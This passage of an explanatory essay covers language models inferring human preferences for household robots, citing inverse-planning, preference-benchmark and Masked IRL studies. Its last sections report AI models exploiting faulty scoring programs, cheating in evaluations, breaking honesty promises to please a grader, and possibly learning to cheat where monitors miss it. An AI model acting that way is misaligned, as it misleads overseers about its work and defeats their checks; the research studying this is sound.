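Another reader objected that statements like "she did this, so she must want that" are rare in text and often wrong, because people find it hard to describe their goals. It may be easier for a model to predict what someone with a given goal would do, and Bayes' rule can turn such predictions into conclusions about goals. Someone else tried Armstrong's questions on two versions of GPT-3 and got sensible answers only from the one trained on human feedback. If that is typical, the assumptions come partly from whoever designed the feedback.

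In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, list 20 hypotheses about a person's taste in restaurants and estimate how likely each possible step would be under each hypothesis. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hypothesis from the steps the person took. In one test, the person walks away from a Chinese restaurant until she can see that the Japanese one is closed, then comes back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that she likes Japanese food most, Chinese second and Mexican third. The combined system gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4 percent, whereas GPT-4o gave it 1.2 percent when asked directly.

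The prior in that test was uniform, so the language model supplied only the hypotheses and the predictions. The hypotheses alone are useful. The robot with no feature for noise wrongly inferred from Alice's detour that she liked carpets, and a language model could have added "someone is asleep in the next room" to the robot's list of possible explanations.

### Stating a preference before acting on it

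General knowledge covers what most people want, but a household robot serves particular people. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on 290 household preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it. A model receives three records of a simulated person's past behaviour in various rooms, but is not told which preference matters. It then gets a vague instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a new room. In the paper's two-stage method, the model first writes down the preference that seems relevant and then makes a plan that follows it.

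They measured planning error as the number of steps one would have to add, remove or replace to get the right plan. The main experiments covered rules about where and how things belong, and rules about the order of tasks. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked from written logs of the person's actions:

| | Where and how things belong | Order of tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
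| Names the right preference, no past behaviour | 82% | 19% | 50% |
| Names the right preference, three records | 92% | 78% | 85% |
| Planning error, straight from the records | 6.07 | 21.92 | 14.00 |
| Planning error, preference stated first | 2.41 | 12.48 | 7.45 |
| Planning error, given the true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 | 4.96 |

Having the model write down the person's preference before planning roughly halved the error. A record of someone's behaviour includes many details about the room and its objects, while the written sentence keeps only the rule. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro planned directly from videos of a person who washed fruit before cutting it, it often skipped the washing. Asking a model to consider the person's preference without writing it down also helped a good deal.

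The last row shows that GPT-5.5 followed rules about where things belong almost perfectly when it knew them, so most of its mistakes with those rules came from not knowing them. It still had difficulty with rules about order even when it knew them.

Video is a bigger obstacle, because a robot in a real home would depend on its cameras, and Gemini named the right preference from video only 58 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues also chose which past episodes to show the model, but a robot would have to find the relevant ones among months of memories.

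### Learning from what people put right

People also reveal preferences when they correct a robot's work. If Alice moves a mug that the robot has just put down, the robot can observe what the table looked like before, what changed, and that she made the effort to change it. RLSP has to infer all of this from a single observation of the room.

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, use such adjustments together with spoken instructions. A language model summarises them as a preference in words and uses it in later plans. When the list of stored preferences gets too long, the model condenses it into more general traits. A separate program works out exact positions for the objects so that they don't collide or fall over.

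The benchmark covers 15 household activities in 22 scenarios. In simulated tests of tidying a table with five to ten everyday objects, the researchers scored how closely the inferred preference matched the true one in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The system scored 0.86, and 0.39 without the part of the prompt that teaches the model to learn preferences. Including that part raised the score for applying a preference to new scenes much less, from 89.0 to 93.3.

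With plain boxes and cylinders, the application score rose from 66.7 to 85.5. The gain was smaller with everyday objects, possibly because a model's general knowledge already covers roughly where people put cups and books, although the preferences in the two tests also differed. Li and colleagues noticed that the language model already had many common preferences, so they used more distinctive ones in their larger simulations. They ran all of this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old in 2025.

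An adjustment is good evidence of a preference, but making no adjustment is much weaker evidence. Alice may leave the mug where the robot put it because she likes it there, or because she is late for work.

### Using instructions to interpret demonstrations

Words can also help a robot decide which parts of a demonstration matter. Suppose Alice guides a robot arm carrying coffee along a curve that passes close to her and far from her laptop. She may want the coffee near her, or away from the laptop, or she may prefer curved paths. If she says "stay away from the laptop", the robot can rule out most of these explanations.

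*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) has a language model read the instruction and mark which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, the program adds random noise to each of the other numbers and penalises the learned reward if it changes. With this penalty, the demonstrations can partly correct the language model's mistakes. Deleting the other numbers would be simpler, but the program would lose the information in any that the language model had marked wrongly.

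The method also handles vague instructions. If Alice says only "stay away", the language model compares her demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests an explanation for the difference. It found the intended instruction 76.4 percent of the time in a test with six simple preferences.

An earlier method that used the instruction without marking relevant features needed about 4.7 times as much data to do equally well in simulation. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the new method's regret was 44.8 percent lower than the earlier method's. With perfect marking, regret was 59.4 percent lower, so the language model's mistakes still increased regret.

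Marking features this way can do harm when constraints are tacit, though. If the instruction mentions only the laptop, the correct marking in these experiments treats the position of the person at the table as irrelevant, and the reward function is trained not to depend on it. That suits the simulated users, who were indifferent to whatever they left out, but a real user who doesn't mention people presumably still doesn't want hot coffee spilled on her. A language model with common sense might mark the person as relevant anyway, but these tests would count that as an error.

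### The vase that Alice wants to smash

A robot can learn from a language model that people usually want their vases intact, but not that Alice keeps a particular vase for smashing practice.

Suppose the robot starts with odds of 99 to 1 that Alice is careful with the vase rather than wanting it broken. In the earlier example, a careful Alice broke the vase within three trips 14 percent of the time, and an Alice who wanted it broken almost always did. If the robot finds the vase in pieces after three trips, the odds fall only to about 14 to 1, so it still concludes that the breakage was an accident, and in most homes it would be right. If Alice replaces the vase and the same thing happens twice more, the odds become about 3.5 to 1 that she wants her vases broken.

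A prior that is right about 99 households in 100 is wrong about one, and only evidence from that household can identify it. A stronger prior takes more evidence to overturn. If the prior odds were 9,999 to 1, the robot would need to find five broken vases to outweigh the prior.

Without any record of the person's behaviour, GPT-5.5 named 82 percent of the preferences about where and how things belong, but only 19 percent of those about the order of tasks. General knowledge includes conventions about where to keep perishables, but not whether Alice eats before or after she tidies the kitchen. The tidying methods that learn from many homes have the same limitation, so they also use information about how the owner has arranged some of her things.

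### Knowing what someone wants and doing it

A machine can correctly infer what someone wants and still not act on it. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes exploited faulty scoring programs. After o3 planned one such exploit, the evaluators asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently described its exploits as acceptable.

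Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference on one task that METR tested. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures, which show that o3 planned to exploit the scoring in 80 percent of runs, with or without that request. When the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended, it planned to do so in 95 percent. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the increase may be chance.

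Tests of newer models suggest that some of this behaviour does come from misunderstanding. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute examined in its 2026 cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong in less than half of cases. But in some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

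*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) tested how much a model's behavior depends on the wording of its prompt. Hoang told GPT-6 Astra that he was testing "your ability" to play chess, and it used a chess program it found on the computer in all 20 games. When he changed the phrase to "your own reasoning", it used the program in one game out of ten. He found this wording after trying 41 versions of the prompt. Hoang argues that failing to infer an implicit rule is different from knowingly breaking one. The model may have failed to infer the rule, but his result is also compatible with a model that understood the rule and follows only explicit ones. As a reader of his post pointed out, someone who relies on such a system has to know in advance that it will do what they mean.

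*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated knowledge from motivation more directly. The researchers took versions of o3 from partway through its training, before any safety training, and trained copies further on invented documents. In one set, the program grading the model rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

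The late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The documents described the leadership's wishes in every case, but late in training the model mostly did what it expected the grader to reward. Released models go through further training, so these rates don't apply to them.

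Later models may be better. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported findings that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a lower rate of cheating doesn't show why it fell. METR had warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

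IRD assumes that the machine will optimise the reward it has inferred. In Lavaland this is guaranteed, because the planner takes the inferred weights as its input. A language model agent has no such input. It may have an accurate estimate of what the user wants, but training determines whether it acts on that estimate.

Training may not settle this, just as a map without lava can't distinguish candidates A and B. Højmark and colleagues point out that if the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that does what the developers intend. More training of the same kind can't separate the two. Better inference about people's wishes could even make the approval-seeking model harder to detect, because it could predict more precisely what people would object to.

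Engineers could restore IRD's assumption by using the language model only to propose candidate rewards and their probabilities, and leaving the decisions to an ordinary planner. The planner would then reliably pursue the inferred reward, including any mistakes in it. If the language model overrated some strange outcome that nobody had written about, the planner might seek it out. This is a version of the worry that an optimising system would fool its interpreter. So even with a prior good enough to keep it out of the lava, the robot would still need to plan cautiously in unfamiliar situations.
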